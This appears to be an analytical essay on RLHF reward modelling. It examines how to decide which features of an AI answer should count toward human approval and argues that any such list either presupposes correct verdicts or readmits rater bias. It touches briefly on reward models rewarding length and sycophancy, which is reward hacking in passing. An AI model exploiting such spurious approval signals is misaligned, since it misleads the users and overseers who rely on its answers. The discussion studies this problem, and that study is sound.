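# Which features of an AI's output should count toward human approval: the circularity problem in drawing up the list

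## What the test of approval asks, and why it needs a list of features

Developers of chatbots and similar AI systems train them partly on human approval. Approval here means a person's favourable judgment of an output, expressed as a rating, a vote or a choice between two outputs. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to score any answer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score high.

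*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. If the reward model gives two answers the scores s₁ and s₂, it predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)). This probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so equal scores give 50% and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. It does not distinguish between a rater choosing an answer because it was right and choosing it because it was long, so if long answers tended to win, longer answers get higher scores. Machine-learning researchers call a feature like this spurious because it predicts approval but should not count towards it.

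The method therefore depends on an assumption about the raters. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) calls it method-independence, meaning that judgments from different annotators, framings and contexts are interchangeable. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) break it into parts, including that each rater has a preference about the output and that the rating task captures it. They find this plausible when one answer is clearly better than the other, but doubt it for judgments about values.

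The doubt goes back to experiments on how people choose. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best known of them, in which students read that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 was told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of them. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes restated as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. Each group saw one version, so the figures do not show any individual changing their choice.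 But if the groups were alike, at least half of the respondents would have chosen differently under the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical". Their demonstration depends on that equivalence, which is open to dispute. If it holds, the switch from lives saved to lives lost is a frame, meaning a feature that can move a judgment without being a good reason for it, and the shift in the answers is a framing effect. A feature here is any describable property of an output or its presentation, such as accuracy, length, tone or position on the screen. It is reason-relevant if it is a good reason to approve or disapprove.

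### The test

The reason-sensitivity test is one proposed way to find out whether a person's approval of an AI's output is genuine. The tester changes features of the output and checks whether the approval changes too. It should change when the features that give good reasons for approval change, and stay the same when only the framing does. To run the test, somebody must first sort the features into these two kinds, and this sorting is called the relevance list.

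R is the set of reason-relevant features, and N is the set of frames. We represent an output as a pair (r, n), where r gives the values of the features in R and n gives the values of those in N. A(r, n) is the rater's approval of that output. The rater passes the test if two conditions hold.

- Invariance: A(r, n) = A(r, n′) for every r and every pair n, n′. Changing only frames changes nothing.
- Direction: if r′ improves on r in one feature of R, then A(r′, n) is at least as high as A(r, n), and for each feature in R it is strictly higher in at least one case.

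The second condition uses the phrase "at least as high" because a rater who answers yes or no cannot approve more of something she already approves of. The condition also requires the list to give a direction for each feature as well as its name. "Accuracy" and "rudeness" may both belong in R, but approval should rise with accuracy and fall with rudeness.

Both conditions have precedents in software testing. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formalised invariance for trained predictors. Let Z be the information that should not influence a prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except in cases of probability zero. The definition takes Z as given and includes no method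 for identifying it. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and they leave each analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious in the application at hand.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a kit for testing language software. One test swaps the place names in tweets about airlines, which should not change a tweet's sentiment, and Google's commercial sentiment analyser failed in 20.8% of cases. Another tests the direction of change by adding hostile phrases such as "You are lame", which should not make a tweet more positive. The analyser's score rose by more than a small tolerance in 34.6% of cases. But for software that decides whether two questions are duplicates, replacing England with Turkey in one of them should change the verdict. A feature is therefore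 a frame only relative to a task, and a tester who wants edits that preserve the right answer must already know which edits do so.

Changing only the frames is harder than the notation suggests. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful because of the added detail. Enthusiasm may be a frame, but changing it can also change the amount of detail, which is not a frame. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which proposes reward models that ignore length, similarly acknowledges that it is very hard to construct a length-50 counterpart to a response of length 100. Halving the length usually removes some of the content. A tester who finds that approval fell when a response was shortened still has to decide exactly what changed.

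### One rater, several lists

We can set that difficulty aside by supposing that the features can be cleanly separated. An answer is correct (c = 1) or wrong (c = 0), and its tone is confident (t = 1) or hesitant (t = 0). A rater approves if the answer is correct, confident or both, so of the four possible combinations she rejects only the one that is wrong and hesitant.

Suppose the list counts correctness but not tone, so R = {c} and N = {t}. If a wrong answer's tone changes from hesitant to confident, she starts to approve of it. She therefore fails the test, because only a feature in N has changed. (Testing only correct answers would have missed this, because she approves of those in either tone.) Now suppose the list counts both features in an answer's favour, so R = {c, t}. N is empty, so invariance holds trivially. Correctness wins her approval for a hesitant answer, confidence wins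 it for a wrong one, and neither ever makes her withdraw it, so she passes.

| Features that count (R) | Frames (N) | Directions | Result for the same rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | t | correctness in favour | Fails: tone flips her verdict on a wrong answer |
| c, t | none | both in favour | Passes |
| c, t | none | correctness in favour; confidence in favour if the answer is correct, against if it is wrong | Fails: confidence wins approval for a wrong answer |

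Her four judgments are the same in every row. The last list is also realistic. Many people would say that a confident tone is a merit in a correct answer and a fault in a wrong one, and a list that reflects this needs directions that depend on other features.

The passing row is an instance of a general result. If R contains every feature whose change, on its own, alters the rater's approval in at least one case, and N contains all the other features, then every rater passes the invariance condition. Any change confined to N can be made one feature at a time, and by definition no step alters her approval, so the whole change doesn't either. Even someone who approves only of answers on the left of the screen passes, because position is in R. If the tester also infers the directions from the rater's behaviour, and lets them vary with the other features, every rater passes the direction condition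 too.

A method can come close to doing this unintentionally. Yang and colleagues point out that many earlier corrections for spurious features require someone to name the features, and that nobody can anticipate them all. Their own method splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part determines the score. Training makes the causal part predict the raters' choices and pushes information that predicts those choices out of the non-causal part. If raters favour confident wrong answers, tone helps predict their choices, so training pushes information about tone into the causal part. A further penalty limits how much the causal part retains, which may remove weaker influences. Yang and colleagues do report less sensitivity to length and to sycophancy (flattering the user), but they had already classed both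 as spurious.

### Two ways for a list to fail

The list has to come from somewhere, and the example shows what can go wrong at either end.

Whoever writes the row that puts tone among the frames must hold that two answers which differ only in tone deserve the same verdict. If correctness also counts in favour and approval is yes-or-no, the only pattern of judgments left is to approve exactly the correct answers. The list therefore specifies the correct approvals, and only someone who already knows them can write it. This is presupposition, the first way in which a source can fail. Anyone who knew the correct approvals could skip the test and compare the rater's verdicts with them directly.

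The more the list leaves open, the less serious the problem of presupposition is. If R contains one yes-or-no feature that counts in favour, only one pattern of approval passes. With two such features, two patterns pass (approve if either is present, or only if both are), and with three, nine pass. A person can be sure that accuracy and clarity both count in favour of an answer without knowing whether an accurate but muddled one deserves approval, so she can write the list without knowing exactly which answers deserve approval. But she still needs to know which features count and in which direction, and that is a good part of what was in question.

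The alternative is to ask the raters which features should count, or to infer the list from what they approve of. If most raters are influenced by tone, like the rater in the example, their judgments put tone into R, and the influence that the list was meant to catch becomes a listed reason. This is the second way to fail, called readmission, in which the influence of frames returns because the list is drawn from judgments they have already influenced. It can also cause a careful rater to fail the test. If she ignores tone and approves of exactly the correct answers, she fails because she never responds to one of the listed features.

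Ordinary approval data is likely to show such influence. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that human feedback reflects the interface that collects it as well as the rater's preferences. Choosing better-informed raters may not help much. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) describe a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share who favoured radiation was 18% when they read survival rates and 44% when they read the same statistics as death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. Removing such frames before asking people for their approval would require a list of them.

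Tversky and Kahneman suggest a way to avoid the circularity in their statement of invariance, which covers descriptions that the decision maker "on reflection" would regard as the same problem. The rater's considered judgment, rather than her first reaction, then determines which features belong on the list. Whether framing affects that judgment is an empirical question that the definition cannot settle.

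The list could come from four sources. The designers of the test or the model can stipulate it, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* does when it takes length as its example of a spurious factor. A normative theory (a general account of what makes something a good reason) might imply it. The raters might agree on it among themselves. Or it might follow from the definition of the task, which is close to the proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to their social role, such as that of an assistant. The approval data alone cannot supply the list, for reasons that follow from a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann.

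### An empty test and a conditional one

Calling the test circular can express two different complaints. The test is viciously circular if the list is computed from the approvals under test, because then no rater can fail and passing is uninformative. If somebody fixes the list without consulting those approvals, raters can fail, but whether a rater counts as sensitive to reasons is conditional on the list. Anyone who accepts the list has to accept the result, though critics can change an entry and run the test again. A list that other raters supply falls in between, since it can expose an individual's quirks but not an influence that the whole group shares.

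Ghafouri and colleagues ran a test much like the conditional version, though their annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100, rather than approving AI outputs. They took seven pairs of similar prompts, each rated by up to 100 annotators, and wrote the list of features themselves. They judged three pairs equivalent in all but wording. For the other four, they fixed in advance which prompt was worse, on grounds such as the vulnerability of the target or the amount of graphic detail. Some annotators failed the test, so it was not empty. On the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in other technical terms. On the other four pairs, annotators rated the worse prompt as less harmful by more than 15 points in 7.9% of the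 comparisons.

It did depend on the list, which Ghafouri and colleagues themselves call interpretive and open to contest. One of their "equivalent" pairs asks how to find weaknesses in a closed-source app. The first version speaks of a security researcher who will not exploit them, the second of someone studying penetration testing. By their figures this pair produced about 20 of the 47 failures on equivalent prompts. A critic could say that a promise not to exploit the weaknesses is a reason to rate the first version as less harmful, and strike those failures out, which would leave a rate of about 14% on the other two pairs. (The average ratings of the two versions were almost the same, 48.2 and 49.3, so the annotators as a group did not treat the promise as a reason.)

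In a pair of prompts about self-injury, by contrast, the paper's list does count a stated good purpose. One prompt adds that the writer wants to understand the risks to avoid them, so under the list it should score as less harmful. About two thirds of the annotators rated the two prompts within 15 points of each other. The scheme in the paper's appendix classes that gap as marginal, a possible sign that the annotators missed the difference. If the stated purpose were listed as a frame instead of a reason, the same ratings would count as consistent.

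## Proofs that approval data do not determine the list

Without a stipulation, collecting more ratings cannot settle a disputed entry in the list, such as the stated purpose in the self-injury prompts. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; conference version 2018). Their proof concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does, but it carries over to approval with little change.

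### One record of verdicts, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two functions, a reward function and a planner. The reward function V gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation, and represents what the person wants. (They call it R, but this report uses R for the reason-relevant features.) The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, which fixes one action for each situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy π, and any pair (p, V) with p(V) = π is compatible with it.

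For a rater, the situations are the outputs she sees, and the actions are approving and rejecting them. Her policy is the complete record of her verdicts. V is what she values in an output, and p is whatever turns those values into verdicts, whether careful reading, haste or a weakness for confident prose.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function V, some planner p satisfies p(V) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So the record of verdicts rules out no hypothesis about what the rater values.

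More data would not solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already grant the observer perfect knowledge of the policy, including what the person would do in situations that never came up. The result therefore also applies to the reason-sensitivity test, which only yields more of the rater's verdicts. A tester who rewrites an answer in a hesitant tone and sees approval fall learns that tone affects this rater's approval, but she has no more grounds than before for calling tone a reason or a frame.

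The ambiguity can also lead to poor results for the person an AI system serves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the system does for a person whose reward function it cannot know, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

### Preferring simple explanations

A planner that ignores its input is an odd account of a person, and the usual way to exclude odd accounts is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. Applying p to V is a simple operation, so a short program for a pair gives a program for the policy that is hardly longer. The policy's own complexity is therefore, near enough, a floor for every compatible pair. Any pair that a few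 extra lines of code can build from the policy must lie close to that floor, and they build three, which they call degenerate:

- The indifferent pair has a reward function that is zero everywhere and a planner that returns π regardless. The person wants nothing.
- The greedy pair has a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.
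- The anti-greedy pair reverses the signs of that reward function, and its planner picks the lowest reward. She gets everything wrong.

We can apply these to the rater from the earlier example, who approves an answer if it is correct (c), confident (t) or both. If her own values determine which reasons are good, each explanation of her verdicts implies a relevance list. The table also includes the explanation most people would suspect, that she cares about correctness but is swayed by tone.

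| Explanation of her verdicts | What she values | Features that count (R) | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy pair | Answers that are correct, confident or both | c and t, both in favour | Passes |
| Swayed by tone | Correct answers | c, in favour | Fails: tone flips her verdict on a wrong answer |
| Indifferent pair | Nothing | None | Fails: only frames ever move her |
| Anti-greedy pair | Answers that are wrong and hesitant | c and t, both against | Fails: approval rises where it should fall |

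Thus the four verdicts fit both "she values confident tone" and "confident tone sways her", but she passes only under the first explanation. The greedy pair assumes that she never makes a mistake, which also explains why every rater passes the empty test.

The formula that developers use to train reward models has the same ambiguity. Suppose the score of an answer is a·c + (w + b)·t, where c measures correctness and t measures how confident the tone is. The weight w is how much raters value a confident tone, and b is how much it sways them. If 73% of raters choose the confident one of two equally correct answers, w + b is about 1. A million more comparisons would make that estimate more precise, but w = 1 with b = 0 would still fit exactly as well as w = 0 with b = 1. Ordinary reward-model training in effect sets b to zero.

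Simplicity also cannot be used to distinguish what somebody wants from its exact opposite. For every compatible pair (p, V), there is another pair in which the reward function is −V and the planner flips the sign back before planning. This second pair produces the same behaviour and is about as complex.

These results show that some bad explanations are among the simplest, but not that the right explanation is missing from that group. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with qualitative support, that a reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements of rationality, is much more complex. Such a pair would have to account for the strength of each bias in each situation, including why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people from different cultures explain the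 same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions can change how a person describes her own values.

A critic could challenge the conjecture by comparing it with physics. Physicists also divide what they observe into two parts, laws and initial conditions, and some divisions are silly, such as a "law" that produces the actual history of the universe from any starting point. By the same reasoning, this law is nearly as simple as any other, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Perhaps the shortest program for a person's behaviour does compute it from her real values and biases, in which case the right pair would also have the minimum complexity.

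The objection weakens the conjecture, but the degenerate pairs and the mirror image would still be only a few lines of code longer than the right pair, and that margin depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a contrived language could encode any favoured pair in a single character, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The choice between divisions that predict the same history may matter little in physics, but it is central to the relevance list, because explanations that predict the same verdicts differ in which ones they count as mistakes.

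### Invariance to a variable that someone has to name

Veitch and colleagues call a model counterfactually invariant to Z if changing Z leaves its output unchanged. This condition avoids the problem because the analyst can set Z to anything. A reward model that ignores accuracy when Z is accuracy satisfies the definition just as well as one that ignores tone when Z is tone.

Ordinary data cannot confirm that a model meets the condition either, because the condition concerns texts that nobody wrote. Veitch and colleagues instead derive statistical patterns that invariance would produce in observed data, which depend on how the data arose. Sometimes the text causes the label, as when readers decide whether a review is helpful. If an unobserved common cause then links the label to Z, an invariant model's predictions must be statistically independent of Z. In other data the label causes the text,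 as when a reviewer writes to explain her star rating, and the predictions must be independent of Z only among texts with the same label.

Developers can enforce either condition with a training penalty, but they have to pick the right one. Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews so that they carried a meaningless signal, and measured how often a model's prediction flipped when the signal changed. The penalty that matched the causal structure cut the flip rate to 1.4%, while the mismatched one cut it to 2.8% at best. In a second experiment, which swapped positive and negative adjectives, the mismatched penalty made one set of models more sensitive to the swap. The analyst therefore has to supply a causal account of the data along with Z.

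In approval data, raters read an answer and then judge it, so the text causes the label. If Z is tone and a common cause explains the link between tone and approval, the condition requires that confident and hesitant answers receive the same distribution of scores. But if the writers mostly sounded confident when they were right, confident answers would be more accurate on average, and a reward model that scored accuracy alone would violate the condition. The penalty for violating it would push the model to discard information about accuracy. Veitch and colleagues give this as the main limitation of their method, which discards more than it should if a common cause links Z to parts of the text that Z does not affect. To avoid that loss, an analyst would need to know how tone and accuracy are related, as well as which of them counts.

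### A definition with the true reward inside it

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study how removing one bias from a reward model can shift training pressure onto others. For that purpose they need a definition of a spurious feature, and theirs amounts to a recipe for the relevance list. They fix a set of features φ₁, …, φ_K, such as length, sycophancy and confidence, and an audit distribution, which is the population of prompts and responses on which they take measurements. Let x be the prompt and V the true reward of a response. A feature φᵢ is spurious if

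E[V | x, all the features] = E[V | x, all the features except φᵢ].

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature φᵢ structurally relevant if learning φᵢ could change someone's estimate of how good the response is when she already knows the prompt and the other features.

This is a good account of what a frame is. It is exact, and it lets the same feature be a frame for one set of prompts and a reason for another. But it depends on V, the true reward, which they distinguish from the score that a reward model gives. If V rewards only correct answers, tone is spurious, because it makes no difference once correctness is known. If V rewards answers that are correct or confident, tone is structurally relevant, because it determines whether a wrong answer is rewarded. The rater in the example gives the same four verdicts under either V.

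Evaluating the formula requires knowing how good responses are, at least on average, which is a nearly pure case of presupposition. Replacing V with the raters' average approval would make the formula computable, but that would be readmission, because the formula would then class tone as structurally relevant whenever tone sways the raters.

The result also depends on which features the analyst includes. Suppose only correctness has value, and 80% of confident answers are correct, compared with 40% of hesitant ones. Tone is spurious as long as correctness is among the features. If the analyst never measured correctness, the expected reward is 0.8 for a confident answer and 0.4 for a hesitant one, so the same definition makes tone structurally relevant.

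Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes each feature can vary while the others stay the same, and that a very short text has little room for extra exclamation marks. They generally class length as structurally relevant because a longer answer can be more comprehensive, although length also reflects hedging and flattery. They treat as basic a causal version of the definition, in which a feature is causally spurious if it affects the true reward only through other features, or not at all. The two versions coincide only under further assumptions, including that no hidden cause influences both the features and the reward. They write that the causal partition is "not fully identifiable from preference data alone". Anyone who targets a feature for removal is declaring it spurious, and the paper's results hold relative to that declaration, whether or not it is right.

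They also remark that, under the standard formula for comparisons, preference data determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. This holds only if raters choose according to the true reward apart from random noise, which again assumes that b is zero.

### Inference with a stipulated bias

People constantly attribute wishes and mistakes to one another, and they often agree, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about V or p that observation does not supply. Their paper therefore does not conclude that nobody can know what another person wants, but an AI system would need some of these assumptions too.

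*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) specifies in advance how its agents can err. The agents walk across a small grid to find somewhere to eat. An agent may have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed noodle shop is open. It may also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value and a nearby temptation can overturn a plan. "Naive" agents don't foresee this, while "sophisticated" ones plan around it. Bayesian inference from an observed path gives a joint probability distribution over the agent's preferences, beliefs, type of discounting and level of random noise.

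In one case, the agent eats at a doughnut shop in two of three episodes and takes a long detour to a vegetarian café in the other episode. A model without time inconsistency implies that the agent prefers doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues allow for temptation, the detour looks like an attempt to avoid it, and the probability that the agent prefers the café is 59%.

To check this, they showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was seven points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. The two percentages also measure different things, since 59% is a degree of confidence and 54% is a share of people. Their other experiments give firmer support. When 120 people rated explanations of similar paths, they found giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, the most plausible. When others wrote explanations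 in their own words, the three most common types were also the three that the model ranked highest.

The check shows that the stipulated biases reproduce how people interpret such behaviour. It cannot show that the interpretation is correct, because the agent is a path on a map and has no preferences to compare it with. If every subject had mistaken a strong appetite for weakness of will, their answers would have supported the model just as well. The model also treats undiscounted value as what the agent wants and discounting as the distortion, but a person who wants a doughnut now might not consider that desire distorted. Evans and colleagues justify the check by assuming that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar settings, and they call finding a different standard a priority. A relevance list would need one even more, because people asked whether confident prose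 sways a rater may be swayed by it themselves.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, attribute the error to the evaluator's beliefs about the output. In an early experiment they recall, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because it seemed to be holding a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Someone who knows what the evaluators believed can treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping. In the formal model, each feature's value to an evaluator is multiplied by how strongly she believes the feature is present, and her rating is the sum of these products. If the features and her beliefs are known, the ratings determine her values up to an ambiguity that Lang and Forré characterise. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough across observations.

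Known beliefs do a great deal of work here, as a small example shows. Some answers contain no correct points and others contain three, and each kind comes in a hesitant and a confident version. A rater gives these scores:

| Answer | Score | Points she credits if she counts accurately | Points she credits if confidence adds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct points, hesitant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No correct points, confident | 2 | 0 | 1 |
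| Three correct points, hesitant | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Three correct points, confident | 8 | 3 | 4 |

If she counts accurately, each point is worth 2 and a confident tone is worth another 2. If a confident tone makes her count one point too many, each point is still worth 2 and tone is worth nothing. Each belief model fits all four scores with exactly one set of values, but tone is a reason under the first model and a frame under the second.

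Lang and Forré accept that exact belief models are unrealistic, since nobody has specified the features that people think in, so they propose looser models that cover the true one. An assumption about a rater's beliefs is still easier to test than a bare assertion that tone is a frame, because a tester can ask the rater how many correct points she saw and compare her answer with the true number, without knowing what she values.

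### What intervention adds, and what the proofs leave open

An experimenter who intervenes instead of watching may still need such assumptions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, analyse a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 60% and 20% of the time will seem to her to succeed 80% and 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed 80% and 60% of the time, and who has the same starting beliefs and way of choosing, is just as likely as the first user to make any given sequence of choices. No method that relies on the choices can distinguish the two users better than guessing. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives the general argument. If two possible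 worlds produce the same data but call for different actions, a procedure's chances of picking the right action in each add up to at most one, so it fails at least half the time in at least one of them.

Intervention does help with confirmation bias, which Biechy and colleagues model as a tendency to dismiss failures more often the more confident the user already is. The observer forces a long run of failures on an option the user trusts. An unbiased user gives it up, while a sufficiently confident biased user keeps choosing it. But the observer must know the form of the bias beforehand. If the user overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly, she sees the forced failures just as an unbiased user would, and the intervention reveals nothing about her bias. The set-up also fixes in advance what counts as a failure, and for approval, determining that is much of the list's purpose.

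A comparable intervention on a rater would be to show her that the confident answer she approved is wrong, and ask again. If she withdraws her approval, that suggests she wanted correctness all along, but does not prove it. Her second verdict is also part of her policy, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, there is a planner under which she values confidence and the correction misled her. To dismiss that planner, the tester must assume that better-informed verdicts are better evidence of what she values, which most people would grant but the verdicts do not prove.

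Evidence other than behaviour might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would still have to know what each part of the procedure represented, which is an unsolved problem for human brains.

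The proofs rule out deriving the list from approval data alone, but not from approval data combined with an assumption defended on other grounds. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* names three things that can separate worlds with identical passive data: reliable declarations of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible. The reliability of the declarations and the restrictions on possible worlds both need a defence. For example, a rater's statement that tone does not matter to her is of little use if tone affects her without her noticing.

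The assumption can be weaker than a complete list. It can be a cautious rule, like the one in welfare economics that relies only on choices a person makes under every frame, or a general claim about how bias behaves. Suppose that 73% of hurried raters choose the confident one of two equally correct answers, but only 60% do so when they take their time. In the earlier formula, w + b falls from about 1 to about 0.4. If what a confident tone is worth to the raters does not depend on how long they think, the lost 0.6 was bias. A person could accept that premise without having any view about tone or about which answers deserve approval, so it is a much weaker assumption than the entry "tone is a frame". The remaining 0.4 could be what tone is worth to the raters or a bias that survives reflection, and separating the two would take another assumption.

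## Welfare economics: judging choices when the relevance of a frame is disputed

Economists needed a cautious rule of this kind once experiments showed that people's choices depend on defaults and on the order of the options. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of an internet company that wants to use customers' data to target advertising. Suppose 40% of customers agree when the company has to ask permission first, and 65% when it uses the data unless they object. Customers have the same control over their data either way, so an economist who infers people's preferences from their choices gets two different answers. A developer has the same problem when raters approve an answer in one layout and reject it in another.

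### Who decides that a condition is irrelevant

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each decision as a generalized choice situation (X, d). X is the menu of options and d is an ancillary condition, such as the time of the choice, the option that carries the label "status quo", or a number the person has just seen. An ancillary condition may affect the choice but is "not taken as relevant to a social planner's evaluation". (The planner is economists' name for whoever decides on another person's behalf.)

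Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed nearly the same notation, where A is a menu and f is a frame. They define a frame as observable information that is "irrelevant in the rational assessment of the alternatives" but still affects the choice. For example, a voter may respond to the order of names on a ballot, or a holidaymaker to a picture of a casino table on the front page of a catalogue.

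The two notations are almost interchangeable, but the definitions differ in how relevance is determined. For Bernheim and Rangel, a condition is ancillary because the evaluator stipulates that it is irrelevant. For Salant and Rubinstein, a condition is a frame because a rational assessment would give it no weight, so identifying frames requires a theory of rational assessment. They do not supply one (the philosopher John Broome's rule for telling options apart is a candidate), but they warn that some apparent frames matter. If a matchmaker chooses a man from the set A for a woman f, the best choice depends on the woman, so f is not a frame even though it fits the notation.

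Goldin and Reck appeal instead to the person's own preferences. A feature is a frame if her preference between the options does not depend on it, so the season is not a frame for someone who prefers hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The definition is sensible, but it presupposes the preferences that the economist is trying to discover.

Bernheim and Rangel do suggest one way to draw the line, by imagining that a planner makes the decision instead. A car's colour belongs to the option because a red car is still red when somebody else picks it, while "chosen by her on Tuesday" belongs to the conditions of choice because it stops being true. Applied to AI outputs, this rule makes an answer's position on the rating screen a frame, because the position disappears once a planner picks the answer that the user will read. But the rule classes the answer's confident tone as part of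 the option, because the tone reaches the user whoever picks the answer. The rule therefore sorts the features of the interface well but offers little help with the features of the text, where most of the disputes are.

They don't insist on this rule, and they say their tools give a coherent method "no matter how one draws that line". They warn against only one extreme, which is treating every feature as part of the option. Each option would then appear in only one situation, and a choice made in one situation would offer little guidance about any other. This extreme is the economists' version of the empty test, in which every feature that moves a rater counts as a reason.

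### Unanimous choice

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion requires unanimity across conditions. Let C(X, d) be the set of options that a person is willing to choose from menu X under condition d. She unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available, meaning that y is not in C(X, d) for any menu X that contains both options and any condition d.

This relation cannot form a cycle. Suppose x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and offer her all three options at once. She can't choose y because x is there, or z because y is there, or x because z is there. But she has to choose something, so the three rankings cannot all hold. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that if she picks an option from a menu under a condition that the analyst accepts as evidence, P* does not rank anything else on that menu above it. Any other relation with this property makes fewer distinctions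 than P*.

As an example, take three answers to a maths problem. One solves it fully, one solves half of it and one is wrong, and each comes in a confident and a hesitant version. A rater chooses between them in pairs:

| Tone of the two answers | Full or half | Full or wrong | Half or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tone | Full | Full | Half |
| First confident, second hesitant | Full | Full | Half |
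| First hesitant, second confident | Half | Full | Half |

Suppose she also never picks the wrong answer when she sees all three. If tone is an ancillary condition, the criterion ranks both the full solution and the half solution above the wrong answer, but it does not rank those two against each other, because her choice between them depends on tone.

Suppose instead that tone is part of the option, so that a confident half solution and a hesitant half solution are different options. The same choices then show that she unambiguously chooses a confident half solution over a hesitant full one, assuming a third answer on the menu would not change that. So the half and full solutions are unranked if tone is part of the frame, but treating tone as part of the option produces a ranking that few maths teachers would accept. The remark about drawing the line is therefore true of the method, which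 is not circular under either list, but not of the conclusions. Bernheim and Rangel accept this, and claim only that their framework pinpoints the source of such disagreements.

Some rankings, however, hold whether tone is a frame or part of the option. The rater picks the full solution over the wrong answer in every combination of tones, so if tone becomes part of the option, every version of the full solution still ranks above every version of the wrong answer. In general, if x P* y when a feature is a frame, then every version of x ranks above every version of y when that feature is part of the option, because the choices are the same and the rater never chose y in any of them. Reclassifying a frame this way can add rankings but cannot reverse one. A tester who is unsure about tone can therefore treat it as a frame, and a critic who thinks tone is a reason will still have to accept the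 resulting rankings, as long as the critic agrees that the rater's choices are the right evidence.

### Discarding choices as mistakes

An analyst who wants to rank the full solution against the half solution can discard some of the choices. Ignoring the last row of the table puts the full solution first, while keeping only the last row puts the half solution first. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst do this by specifying a "welfare-relevant domain", the set of choice situations that guide the planner. Shrinking the domain can only add rankings, so a ranking that is unanimous across all the choices will survive if some are later discarded, provided at least one choice from each menu remains. But the analyst needs a reason to discard some choices rather than others.

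The ground for discounting a choice that Bernheim and Rangel develop most fully is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose somebody chooses x after hearing a description of the options, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, the choice of x is the better guide, because the person may not have been able to read the written part. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the street, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that are not suspect. The evidence that a situation is suspect comes from outside the choices, for example from a test of what the person knew or from a brain scan.

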